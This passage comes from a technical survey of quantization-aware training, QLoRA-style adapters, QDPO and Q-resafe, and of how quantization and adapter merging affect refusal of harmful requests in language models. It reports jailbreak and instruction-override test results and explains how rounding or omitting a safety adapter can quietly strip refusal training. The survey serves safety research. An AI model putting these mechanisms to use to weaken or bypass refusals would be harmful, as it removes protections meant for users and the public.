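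OpenAI tested the models on requests for disallowed content and on known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The scores give the share of answers without unsafe content, so higher is safer, the reverse of an attack success rate (ASR). On the jailbreaks, both models scored at least 0.960. A harder set of multi-turn conversations separated the models more:

| Model | Violent wrongdoing | Non-violent wrongdoing |
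|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.817 | 0.692 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.744 | 0.656 |
| o4-mini | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.633 | 0.573 |

A model with 4-bit experts can refuse about as often as o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. How much rounding reduced refusals is unknown, because these evaluations include no 16-bit version of gpt-oss, and o4-mini is a different model. There is also no 16-bit comparison for a weaker result. When users tried to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78.0% of tests and gpt-oss-20b in 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI writes that the cause needs more research. Testing a 16-bit version would show whether rounding is part of it.

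Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card (2025) describes applying QAT to a trillion-weight model during post-training, with 4-bit integer weights in the experts. Moonshot AI chose QAT because reasoning models write very long outputs, and quantization often makes these models perform much worse. The card describes the resulting twofold speedup as "lossless", but it reports scores only for the 4-bit model, with no 16-bit scores for comparison. The tests cover reasoning, general knowledge, search and coding, but not refusal.

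Outsiders can't easily make the missing comparison. Moonshot AI explains how to unpack the 4-bit weights into 16-bit format, but the unpacked values remain on the 4-bit grid, and the unrounded model can't be recovered from them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives more detail. DeepSeek rounded the expert weights to MXFP4 during post-training, along with some activations in the attention mechanism. The training steps are the same as in ordinary QAT, with 32-bit stored weights and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

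In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the trainer rewards the good ones. DeepSeek generates those answers with real 4-bit weights instead of simulated ones, so any reward for refusing would reinforce the low-bit model's own behaviour. DeepSeek also quantizes the teacher and reference models. This saves memory, but if rounding had weakened refusal in a teacher, the student would learn from the weakened version.

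*MobileMoE* (2026), on small models for phones and similar devices, applies QAT in a separate final stage after supervised fine-tuning. This stage rounds weights to 4 bits and activations to 8, and starts at the same low learning rate as the fine-tuning. The data used in this stage is important because the extra training could weaken any refusals learned during fine-tuning.

Other 2026 releases may also have been trained with simulated rounding. A third-party upload, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as trained using QAT with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a paper on faster 4-bit arithmetic, names MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among models released with quantized weights, though a quantized release doesn't prove that the developer trained with simulated rounding.

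### Accuracy below 4 bits

At 2 bits, ordinary post-training quantization (PTQ) usually ruins a model's accuracy, so training is hard to avoid. Recent work has recovered much of that accuracy. *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* (Okoshi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for models that write out their reasoning. The first stage quantizes the model one block of layers at a time, adjusting weights and scales on a mix of 80% reasoning text and 20% web text. The second trains the whole model but updates only the scales. Its loss combines distillation with a supervised term that counts each word more heavily when the full-precision teacher assigns it a high probability.

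The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Weights | GPTQ | Two-stage QAT |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (no quantization) | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 4-bit | 79.2 | not reported |
| 3-bit | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| 2-bit | 4.6 | 55.1 |

The paper's headline gain of "50.45%" at 2 bits is a difference in percentage points. The 2-bit model is still 25 points below the original, and the loss is uneven: its score fell from 94.0 to 80.4 on a mathematics test and from 73.0 to 28.5 on a coding test. Training used 328 million tokens of text for the 8-billion-weight model and 968 million for a 1.7-billion-weight model. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, science and instruction-following, so they do not directly measure refusal.

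One experiment by Okoshi and colleagues does suggest a risk to refusal. When they ran the first stage at 2 bits on web text alone, Qwen3-8B scored 5.3 on the mathematics test, compared with 40.0 on the mixed text. Its common-sense scores were similar with either text (63.4 and 60.8). Skills from post-training seem to survive only if the quantization data includes examples of them, while knowledge from pretraining mostly survives without such examples. Refusal also comes from post-training, so quantizing on text without refusals might weaken it too, although nobody has tested this.

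Their loss experiments also give a rough idea of how sensitive a combined loss can be. They varied the weights of the two terms on Qwen3-1.7B and measured mathematics scores:

| Loss | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 78.2 | 22.8 |
| Distillation only | 82.8 | 2.2 |
| Both (weights 0.2 and 1) | 82.7 | 48.6 |

The balance between the two loss terms makes little difference at 3 bits but largely decides whether the model can do the task at 2 bits. The combined loss's score of 48.6 matches the result of a run with three passes over the data, and the paper doesn't state whether the other two 2-bit runs were as long. But the combined loss also reached 38.1 after a single pass, well ahead of either term alone. A trainer who added a refusal term at 2 bits would have a third weight to set and would probably need to search for a good value.

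Supervised training on written refusals might also be a poor choice at 2 bits. Replacing the combined loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which such training uses, cut the one-pass score from 38.1 to 22.7. Okoshi and colleagues argue that cross-entropy made the model worse than having no second stage, but their tables are inconsistent on this point. One gives 28.6 for the model before that stage, and another gives 18.7 for what appears to be the same model.

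Sukthanker and colleagues get good 2-bit results while training much less. They use vector quantization, which, like AQLM, stores groups of weights as references to a learned table, the codebook. Their recovery stage freezes the references and trains only the codebook entries, by distillation from the full-precision model. For Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, the average over seven question-answering tasks is 71.0 at 16 bits. It falls to about 29, roughly the level of guessing, when ordinary PTQ rounds each weight separately to 2 bits. Vector quantization gives 61.8 before the recovery stage and 63.8 after it.

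The recovery stage helps more when the model has to write out an answer. On the same Phi-4-mini, it raised the grade-school mathematics score from 44.9 to 57.7 and the coding score from 8.5 to 28.7. Compared with the full QAT baseline, it used about half the compute and 9.0 GB of memory instead of 53.8 GB.

Unlike the other scores, instruction-following barely changed in that run, going from 34.0 to 34.2, and it fell by 1.2 to 4.6 points in the four other Phi-4-mini runs. These experiments don't test refusal either, but they show that recovering one ability can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A developer who restores a 2-bit model's mathematical ability therefore shouldn't assume that its refusals have recovered too.

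### Safety-minded QAT since 2025

In 2025, Chen and colleagues called "safety-in-mind QAT" a promising direction for future work, which would protect refusal during quantization instead of repairing it afterwards. No one seems to have published an experiment yet that trains all of a language model's weights through simulated rounding with a refusal term in the loss. This report may have missed one, especially among papers on ternary models or preference training.

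The closest published methods each differ from this approach. Chen and colleagues used DPO for safety training after LLM-QAT had quantized the model. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) uses adapters instead of training all the weights. CAQ, from *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), and *Q-realign* (2026) add a safety loss to post-training quantization and train only the quantizer.

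OpenAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek may already be doing safety-minded QAT, if their refusal training runs on rounded weights. Showing that it helps would require a second run on the same data, with the safety training done at 16 bits and the weights rounded afterwards. That would be very expensive for a model with a trillion weights, but for one with 7 billion, the memory estimates above suggest that two large GPUs might be enough.

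## Safety training with QLoRA adapters on 4-bit weights

QLoRA can train a 7-billion-weight model in about a sixteenth of the memory that full quantization-aware training (QAT) needs, because it starts from 4-bit weights and never changes them. When Chen and colleagues used QLoRA to train Llama on harmless conversations, the model answered 42.3% of harmful requests, but those conversations weren't meant to teach refusal. The same procedure becomes safety training if the training data contain refusals.

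### NF4 and its block scales

QLoRA's 4-bit format, NF4, stores each weight as one of 16 codes. Each code stands for a fixed level between −1 and 1. Dettmers and colleagues give these levels, here to three decimal places:

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1.

The levels come from the quantiles of a normal distribution, calculated separately for the negative and positive halves so that one level is exactly zero.

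To store a block of 64 weights, the software divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block, which serves as the scale, and picks the nearest level. To use a weight, it looks up the level and multiplies by the scale. If the four weights from the earlier example were in a block whose largest weight is 0.70, the result would be:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.70 | Nearest NF4 level | Restored weight |
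|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| −0.33 | −0.471 | −0.525 | −0.368 |
| 0.12 | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.113 |
| −0.04 | −0.057 | −0.091 | −0.064 |

The evenly spaced grid turned the last two weights into 0.1 and 0. NF4 is closer on both but slightly further off on −0.33.

Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues therefore quantize the scales to 8 bits too, which cuts the overhead to about 0.127 bits per weight.

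### A training step on a harmful request

Suppose the training example is a request for help building a weapon, paired with a written refusal. The step runs as follows:

1. The software loads the frozen 4-bit weights and attaches an adapter, the thin matrices $A$ and $B$, to each linear layer. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $AB$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the plain 4-bit model.
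2. As the text passes through a layer, the software converts that layer's blocks to a temporary 16-bit matrix $\hat{W}$ and computes $Y = X\hat{W} + \gamma XAB$. Here $X$ is the layer's input and $\gamma$ is a constant.
3. The trainer computes the supervised loss on the refusal, or the DPO loss if the example also includes a harmful answer.
4. The trainer works backwards through the layers to find the gradients for $A$ and $B$.
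5. The optimizer updates $A$ and $B$, and nothing else.

If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $Y$, the gradients in step 4 are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \gamma (XA)^\top G, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \gamma X^\top G B^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = G(\hat{W} + \gamma AB)^\top.$$

The last expression carries the error signal to earlier layers. It contains the rounded weights, so every adapter learns to produce refusals from a model with rounding errors. $A$ gets no gradient on the first step, because $B$ is still zero.

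Adapters reduce the memory DPO needs. If the reference model is the quantized model before safety training, the trainer can get its probabilities by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second model in memory. Using the full-precision model as the reference would take another 14 GB for 7 billion weights, unless the trainer computes the reference probabilities in advance.

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues ran the supervised version on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, training only on the preferred answers. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, they kept the base in NF4 and trained rank-64 adapters for 10,000 steps of 16 examples, about one pass over the data. They were mainly interested in chat quality and general knowledge, so these runs don't show how much the adapters increased refusal. Chen and colleagues later compared supervised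 and DPO training through QLoRA as alternatives to Q-resafe.

In the 2023 experiments, adapters matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B when they were on every linear layer, but not when they were only on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. With adapters on every linear layer, their rank made little difference. This may still help with safety training, but the experiments used ordinary instructions, and refusal might need adapters on fewer layers or more.

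### Memory at rank 64

Rank-64 adapters on every linear layer give LLaMA-7B about 160 million trainable parameters, or 2.4% of the model. QLoRA saves most of its memory by storing optimizer state for only these parameters.

| What the trainer stores | LLaMA-7B, rank 64 |
|---|---|
| 4-bit base model | 5.05 GB |
| Adapters, 16-bit | 0.32 GB |
| Adapter gradients, 16-bit | 0.32 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 1.28 GB |
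| Total | 6.97 GB |

The figure for the base model comes from Dettmers and colleagues. The other figures are calculated at 2 bytes per 16-bit number and 4 bytes per 32-bit number. The equivalent total for full QAT is 112 GB, and neither total includes activations. *LoftQ* lists 15 GB for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on one 384-token text at a time, so a real run may need about twice the total in the table. That still fits on a 24 GB consumer card.

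### Three ways to deploy the adapter

After training, the developer has a 4-bit base and a 16-bit adapter. Keeping them separate is simplest. The base stays small, the adapter adds 0.32 GB, and each layer does two extra small matrix multiplications. The deployed model should then match the one the trainer tested.

Serving software can apply the adapter wrongly. Sandha and colleagues found that on a small development model, a separate adapter acted at only 0.4 to 0.5 of its proper strength because the software rounded the base layer's output to 16 bits before adding the adapter's small contribution, then rounded the sum. BF16, the 16-bit format they used, represents numbers between 64 and 128 in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100. In another case, the serving engine ignored the adapter on 80 of 232 modules without reporting an error. A separate safety adapter can also be left out,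 and anyone who loads the base without it gets the model as it was before refusal training.

The developer can instead merge the adapter into 16-bit weights, storing $\hat{W} + \gamma AB$ as an ordinary matrix. This removes the extra multiplications but brings a 7-billion-weight model back to 14 GB. The developer has to add the adapter to the restored 4-bit weights, not the original ones, because training adjusted it to compensate for rounding errors that the original weights don't have.

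The last option is to merge and round again, which gives a single 4-bit model with no adapter. It is attractive for deployment but can undo the training. Take an evenly spaced grid with a step of 0.1, and suppose the adapter moves two unrounded weights by 0.02 each:

| Weight before | Weight after | Rounded before | Rounded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.1 |

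The first change disappears and the second becomes five times as large. The outcome depends on how close the weight was to a rounding boundary, not on how much the weight matters for refusal.

With QLoRA, rounding erases small changes more consistently because the base weights already lie on the grid. For example, adding 0.02 to 0.1 gives 0.12, which rounds back to 0.1. Any change smaller than half a step disappears as long as the grid stays the same. But if the adapter changes the largest weight in a block and the quantizer calculates a new scale, even weights that the adapter didn't change can move.

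### How much of the training survives

Sandha and colleagues measured how much of an adapter's update survived merging into Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. The adapter made a very small change, meant to correct mistakes in coding tasks. Merging it into BF16 weights kept 34% of the update, measured by size. Merging it into a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights kept 7%, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

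Merging an adapter into BF16 weights can erase nearly all of its trained improvement. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data scored 63.5 on a coding benchmark after merging, compared with 63.3 for the untuned model in the same set-up. The merged model still loaded and ran normally, so the loss was easy to miss. A lost refusal update would be just as easy to miss, so the developer should test refusal on the merged model as well as on the model with its adapter.

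Larger updates survive rounding better. In *QA-LoRA*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions and measured its average accuracy on seven common-sense tasks. QLoRA with its 16-bit adapter scored 62.0. After merging and rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ, the score fell to 59.8, while an untuned 4-bit model scored 57.0. Rounding therefore removed 2.2 points of the tuned model's 5-point lead over the untuned 4-bit model.

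A refusal update could fall anywhere between these two cases. Short safety training at a low learning rate makes small changes, which rounding is more likely to erase. Training longer or at a higher rate would help preserve the changes but risk more damage to helpfulness.

### Adapters that can merge into low-bit weights

QA-LoRA avoids the second rounding by limiting what the adapter can do. It uses an evenly spaced grid with an offset, so that a restored weight is $\hat{w} = \alpha \times \text{code} + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the scale and $\beta$ the offset for a group of weights. If the adapter adds the same amount $c$ to every weight in the group, then

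$$\hat{w} + c = \alpha \times \text{code} + (\beta + c).$$

The developer only has to replace $\beta$ with $\beta + c$. The codes don't change and nothing has to be rounded again, so the merged model computes the same function as the model with its adapter.

QA-LoRA makes the amount equal within each group by summing the layer's inputs over the group before passing them to $A$. With 4,096 inputs and groups of 32, $A$ receives 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This cuts the trainable parameters for LLaMA-7B from 160 million to 89 million. Training time on one GPU fell from 40.0 to 21.5 hours, mainly because the GPU runs 4-bit integer operations faster than NF4 operations.

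| LLaMA-7B, common-sense average | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, merged and rounded again | 59.8 | 56.0 | 38.7 |
| QA-LoRA | 61.8 | 60.1 | 53.7 |

The advantage grows as the grid gets coarser, but it is less reliable on large models. On a general-knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, the 4-bit LLaMA-65B scored 62.1 with QA-LoRA and 63.5 with the merged and re-rounded QLoRA, after tuning on the same data. This result contradicts Xu and colleagues' description of QA-LoRA as consistently better.

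The restriction on the adapter could matter more for refusal than these scores suggest. QA-LoRA has to shift the four weights 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0 by the same amount, for example to 0.72, −0.28, 0.12 and 0.02, so it can't raise one and lower its neighbour. Xu and colleagues tested knowledge and common sense, not refusal, so it is an open question whether refusal training needs such fine changes.

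Sandha and colleagues keep the adapter unrestricted and instead round the sum of base and adapter at every training step, as in ordinary QAT. In BF16, this raised the coding score from 63.5 with the ordinary adapter to 69.1. About 34% of the update survived rounding in both runs, so the gain came from training on the part that survived.

The method was difficult to use at 4 bits because updates smaller than half a quantization step don't change the 4-bit weights. In an early run, no code in the 4-bit layers changed in 105 training steps. The adapter on those layers kept growing, but the model's output provided no signal about whether the growth was useful. Sandha and colleagues eventually left the 4-bit layers unchanged and trained adapters on layers that NVIDIA stores in 8 or 16 bits. Developers who use this method to train refusal in a model whose weights are all 4-bit don't have that option,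 so they would need larger updates.

### Starting closer to the original model

An adapter can also help before any safety training begins. QLoRA starts with $AB = 0$, so its first step begins with the full rounding error. LoftQ starts the adapter as an approximation of that error. It looks for low-bit weights $Q$ and an adapter that together come as close as possible to the original matrix $W$:

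$$\min_{Q,A,B} \lVert W - Q - AB \rVert_F.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. LoftQ first rounds $W$ to get $Q$, then uses singular value decomposition to find $AB$, the best low-rank approximation of the error $W - Q$. It can then round $W - AB$ to get a better $Q$, and repeat. Five iterations on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns took 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

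The table compares QLoRA and LoftQ on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning with rank-64 adapters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The mathematics column gives the percentage of school problems solved.

| Method | Perplexity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 5.08 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 5.70 | 35.1 |
| LoftQ, 4-bit | 5.24 | 35.0 |
| QLoRA, 2-bit | did not converge | did not converge |
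| LoftQ, 2-bit | 7.85 | 20.9 |

At 4 bits, LoftQ's initialization improves text prediction but not mathematics on this model, although it raised the mathematics score of the 13-billion-weight version from 39.9 to 45.0. At 2 bits, training works only with LoftQ. Safety training would probably follow the same pattern, with LoftQ optional at 4 bits and nearly essential at 2, but the LoftQ experiments cover language tasks and don't test refusal.

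There is no particular reason to expect LoftQ's starting point to restore refusal by itself. The decomposition keeps the largest parts of the error, and the parts that damaged refusal may be small. LoftQ also complicates the DPO shortcut described above, because switching the adapter off leaves $Q$ alone, which is worse than the model that training started from. The trainer would have to keep a frozen copy of the initial adapter for the reference model.

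### Recovering 2-bit models by distillation

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization*, trained adapters to repair a 2-bit model without labelled data. They rounded only the gate and up projections of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to 2 bits and kept everything else at 16 bits. These projections are two of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block and hold nearly half the model's weights.

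Das and colleagues attached rank-32 adapters to the 2-bit matrices and trained them by distillation on 10,000 texts that the full-precision model had generated with the same sampling method as LLM-QAT. They define recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that training restored. A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 40 and then rises to 70 has recovered 75%.

| Benchmark | 16-bit | 2-bit before training | 2-bit with adapters | Recovery |
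|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 | 82.2% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 84.9 | 38.4 | 82.5 | 94.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.8 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 90.7% |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA2) | 34.4 | 24.7 | 30.5 | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (TinyGSM8k) | 56.3 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 48.0% |

Recovery was between 80% and 95% on 9 of the 12 benchmarks. Ten thousand labelled examples from an ordinary instruction dataset gave similar results overall to the self-generated text.

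None of the 12 benchmarks tests refusal. TruthfulQA is the closest to a safety test, but it measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and a model could do well on it while answering every harmful request. Recovery also varied widely between tasks, so refusal may not have recovered even if performance on the benchmarks did.

The results also come from an easier case than a fully low-bit model. Das and colleagues propose rounding the remaining layers to 4 bits for deployment but haven't yet tested accuracy recovery in that configuration. They also suggest that developers can merge the adapters or keep them separate. Merging at 2 bits brings back the rounding problem, which can be severe, as the re-rounded QLoRA model's score of 38.7 shows.

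Sukthanker and colleagues object to keeping the adapters separate because 16-bit adapters raise the effective number of bits per weight. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter adds 0.25 bits per weight, which makes a 2-bit matrix an eighth larger. That is one reason they train the quantizer's own table of values instead. The extra storage may still be worthwhile for a developer who wants to restore refusal, provided the adapter does restore it.

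Adapting Recover-LoRA for safety training would require changing the data more than the method. As with LLM-QAT, the trainer could add harmful requests and the full-precision model's refusals to the self-generated text.

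## QDPO and Q-resafe: learning from the unquantized model's answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. People usually choose the better answer, which is slow and expensive. A developer who has quantized a model can label pairs more cheaply by giving each prompt to both the original and quantized models and marking the original's answer as preferred. The quantized model is then trained on these pairs.

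QDPO and Q-resafe both train a quantized model to learn from the unquantized model's answers. Lee and colleagues introduced QDPO (quantization-aware direct preference optimization) in 2024 to restore a chatbot's conversational quality after quantization. Q-resafe, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, applies the same idea to refusing harmful requests and adds a rule for choosing which weights to change.

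### How one changed word alters an answer

Lee and colleagues asked Mi:dm-7B, a Korean-English chat model, to explain the circle of fifths, a diagram from music theory. The 16-bit model called it a musical diagram, having given "musical" a probability of 46.1% and "visual" 14.9% at that point in the sentence. After 4-bit quantization with AWQ, the probabilities were 17.4% for "musical" and 32.4% for "visual", so the model wrote "visual" and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees.

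They call this token-flipping. To measure its effect, they had the 4-bit and 16-bit models answer 1,000 instructions and found the first token at which each pair of answers differed. From that point, three things can push the answers further apart: the flipped token itself, rounding errors already stored in the model's cache of earlier text, and rounding errors in later steps. They tested these in every combination, and the flipped token had by far the largest effect. AWQ reduced the effects of both kinds of rounding error but not the effect of the flipped token.

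Flips happen when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because a small error can then swap them. They could affect refusals, since the first few words often determine whether an answer refuses or complies. But a well-trained model is rarely close to a tie on an obviously harmful request, so borderline requests are probably more at risk. The experiment used ordinary instructions and didn't test this.

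### QDPO step by step

QDPO is quantization-aware training (QAT) with a DPO loss:

1. The full-precision model and the 4-bit model each answer every prompt. The first answer becomes $y_w$ and the second $y_l$.
2. The trainer updates all the weights as in ordinary QAT, but with the DPO loss on these pairs. The reference model is the quantized model as it was before training.

For English, Lee and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the collection behind HH-RLHF. Some of those prompts are harmful requests. If the full-precision model refused one and the quantized model didn't, the resulting pair trained the quantized model to refuse. QDPO may therefore be the closest published method to safety-minded QAT, although its purpose was different and nobody has directly measured its effect on refusal.

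### Why the original's answer counts as better

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem to justify labelling the pairs automatically. Let $\pi_{\text{fp}}$ be the full-precision model and $\pi_{\text{q}}$ the quantized one. Let $y_1$ be the answer that $\pi_{\text{fp}}$ considers likeliest out of all possible answers, and $y_2$ the answer that $\pi_{\text{q}}$ considers likeliest. Then $y_1$ is at least as likely to be preferred to $y_2$ as the reverse:

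$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2) \ge p^*(y_2 \succ y_1).$$

The proof starts from the formula that DPO uses for the reward, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels. It takes the full-precision model as the ideal model $\pi^*$ and the quantized model as the reference, which gives

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{fp}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{fp}}(y_2)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{q}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{q}}(y_2)}\right]\right).$$

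The first logarithm is at least zero because the full-precision model assigns $y_1$ the highest probability, and the second is at most zero because the quantized model assigns $y_2$ the highest probability. The bracket is therefore at least zero, and the probability is at least one half.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion mostly follows from the assumption that the full-precision model is ideal, which makes its most likely answer the preferred one by definition. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a harmful request, and the full-precision model complies 60% of the time while the quantized model complies 45% of the time. Under the theorem, compliance is then the preferred answer. The theorem guarantees that training moves the quantized model towards the original, but this improves safety only where the original is safer.

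The theorem also requires each model's most likely complete answer, which is impractical to find because there are too many possible answers. Software usually approximates it by picking the most likely token at each step, but this can miss the most likely answer. For example, a model might start with "A" 60% of the time and then split evenly between two endings, giving each of those answers a probability of 30%. If it starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and always finishes the same way, the "B" answer is the most likely at 40%, but picking the most likely first token leads to "A".

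Comparing the labels with a judge's preferences is a more practical check. In QDPO's evaluation, GPT-4 compared answers from the 16-bit models with answers from the same models after plain 4-bit rounding. It preferred the 4-bit answer in 24 of the 96 comparisons that Lee and colleagues counted for Mi:dm in English (25%), and in 40 of 120 for Llama-2-7B-Chat (33%). These were test questions rather than training prompts, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the results suggest that a quarter or more of the automatic labels could be wrong as judgments of quality.

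The labels are probably more reliable for refusal. In Chen and colleagues' test, full-precision Llama almost never answered a harmful request, so when it and the quantized model disagree about refusing, the full-precision model is almost always the one that refuses. Full-precision Gemma answered more harmful requests, so more of its labels could be wrong.

### What QDPO recovered

The table gives the share of counted MT-Bench comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the 16-bit model's answer to the quantized model's. A lower share is better for the quantized model. All the models have about 7 billion weights, and activations stay at 16 bits.

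| Model | Plain rounding | AWQ | Distillation | QDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm, English, 4-bit | 69% | 58% | 53% | 40% |
| Mi:dm, Korean, 4-bit | 60% | 62% | not reported | 55% |
| Vicuna, English, 4-bit | 60% | 44% | not reported | 44% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 4-bit | 50% | not reported | not reported | 46% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 3-bit | 62% | not reported | not reported | 53% |

QDPO's clearest success is with Mi:dm in English. On Vicuna it only matches AWQ, which involves no training, and the improvements on Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance.

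How Lee and colleagues counted ties also makes the differences look larger. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Lee and colleagues dropped the pairs it called a tie both times, because two equally bad answers don't show that the models are aligned. Under MT-Bench's usual counting, which keeps these ties, the English Mi:dm figures are 31% for plain rounding, 26% for AWQ, 23% for distillation and 19% for QDPO. The ranking is the same, but QDPO's lead over distillation falls from 13 points to 4.

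On Mi:dm, QDPO recovered most of the conversational quality lost to rounding but little of the general knowledge. The average MT-Bench grade rose from 3.55 after plain rounding to 4.03, close to the original model's 4.09. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose only from 42.5% to 42.7%, compared with 46.6% for the original, and perplexity got slightly worse. A preference method can therefore repair one kind of behaviour, which is encouraging for refusal, while leaving other rounding damage in place.

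The evaluation comes close to measuring safety in one place, the harmlessness score from FLASK, a benchmark that grades 12 skills out of 5. The original Mi:dm scored 4.45 on harmlessness, the rounded model 4.50 and the QDPO model 4.58. Rounding hadn't reduced harmlessness on this test, so QDPO had no loss to recover.

Lee and colleagues also tried QDPO with a 16-bit adapter on a frozen 4-bit base. The 16-bit model won 43% of comparisons, up from 40% with full training, while the memory needed for the trained model fell from 56 GB to 14 GB. They list this version as running with 16-bit weights, so it saves memory during training but not during inference.

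### Q-resafe's algorithm

Q-resafe starts from a model already quantized by any of the four methods that Chen and colleagues compare. They write $Q^0$ for a matrix of quantized weights and $A$ and $B$ for the adapter's two matrices. The procedure has two phases.

The first phase builds the pairs. For each prompt in a calibration dataset, the full-precision model generates $y_w$ and the quantized model generates $y_l$. Only the prompt comes from the dataset, so any harmful answers in the dataset stay out of the pairs. If the full-precision model isn't available, Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model such as GPT or Claude.

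The second phase trains for $T$ steps:

1. At step 0 and every $K$ steps after that, the trainer scores every weight for its importance to safety.
2. The trainer marks the top fraction $\tau$ of weights with a 1 and the rest with a 0. These marks form a mask $M_Q$.
3. A function called MapMask turns $M_Q$ into two smaller masks, $M_A$ and $M_B$, for the adapter matrices.
4. The trainer computes the DPO loss, with the original quantized model as the reference.
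5. The trainer updates only the marked entries of $A$ and $B$. For $A$, the update is

$$A^{t+1} = M_A \odot (A^t - \eta\nabla_A L) + (1 - M_A)\odot A^t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry with a 1 in the mask takes an ordinary gradient step, and an entry with a 0 keeps its value. $B$ follows the same rule.

6. The trainer rounds the product of the two matrices to the low-bit format and adds it to the original quantized weights:

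$$Q^{t+1} = Q^0 + \text{Quant}(A^{t+1}B^{t+1}).$$

The output is the final $Q$. By default, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $K$ is 1,000. The learning rate is 0.000005 and $\beta$ is 0.01.

The trainer repeats the scoring in step 1 because the most important weights may change as the model does. This matters only in long runs. Five passes over 10 examples take at most 50 steps, so the trainer would score the weights only once. An entry that loses its mark keeps the changes it has already received, so in a long run the share of changed entries can grow beyond $\tau$.

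The importance score comes from SNIP, a method for deciding which weights to delete from a network. For a weight $w$ and a loss $L$, it is

$$I(w) = |w \times \nabla_w L|.$$

This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.7 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.007, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.02, so the smaller weight is more important by this measure. The loss is $-\log p(y|x)$, the usual supervised loss on an answer $y$, and the trainer averages the scores over the calibration data.

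### A DPO step with β = 0.01

The DPO loss starts at 0.693 for every pair. Suppose that after some training the log-probability ratio $h$ has risen by 20 for the preferred answer and fallen by 30 for the other. Then

$$L = -\log\sigma(0.01 \times (20 + 30)) = -\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474.$$

The changes of 20 and 30 are sums over all the tokens in an answer, so the change per token is much smaller. If each answer has 100 tokens, the average token in the preferred answer has become about 1.22 times as likely, and the average token in the other about 0.74 times as likely.

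With $\beta = 0.1$, the same changes would reduce the loss to 0.007, and training on that pair would almost stop. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two ratios has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$. At a gap of 50, it has fallen to about 1% of its starting value with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, it falls only from 0.005 to 0.0038, about three-quarters of its starting value.

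Chen and colleagues rely on the DPO loss to preserve helpfulness by keeping the patched model close to the quantized one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the loss constrains the model only weakly, and the low learning rate and short training run probably do more to limit the change.

### Pairs that teach little about refusal

A preference pair for a harmful prompt teaches refusal only if the full-precision model refuses and the quantized model complies.

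| Full-precision model | Quantized model | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | Teaches refusal |
| Refuses | Refuses | Mostly changes the wording of the refusal |
| Complies | Complies | Favours the original's harmful answer |
| Complies | Refuses | Teaches compliance |

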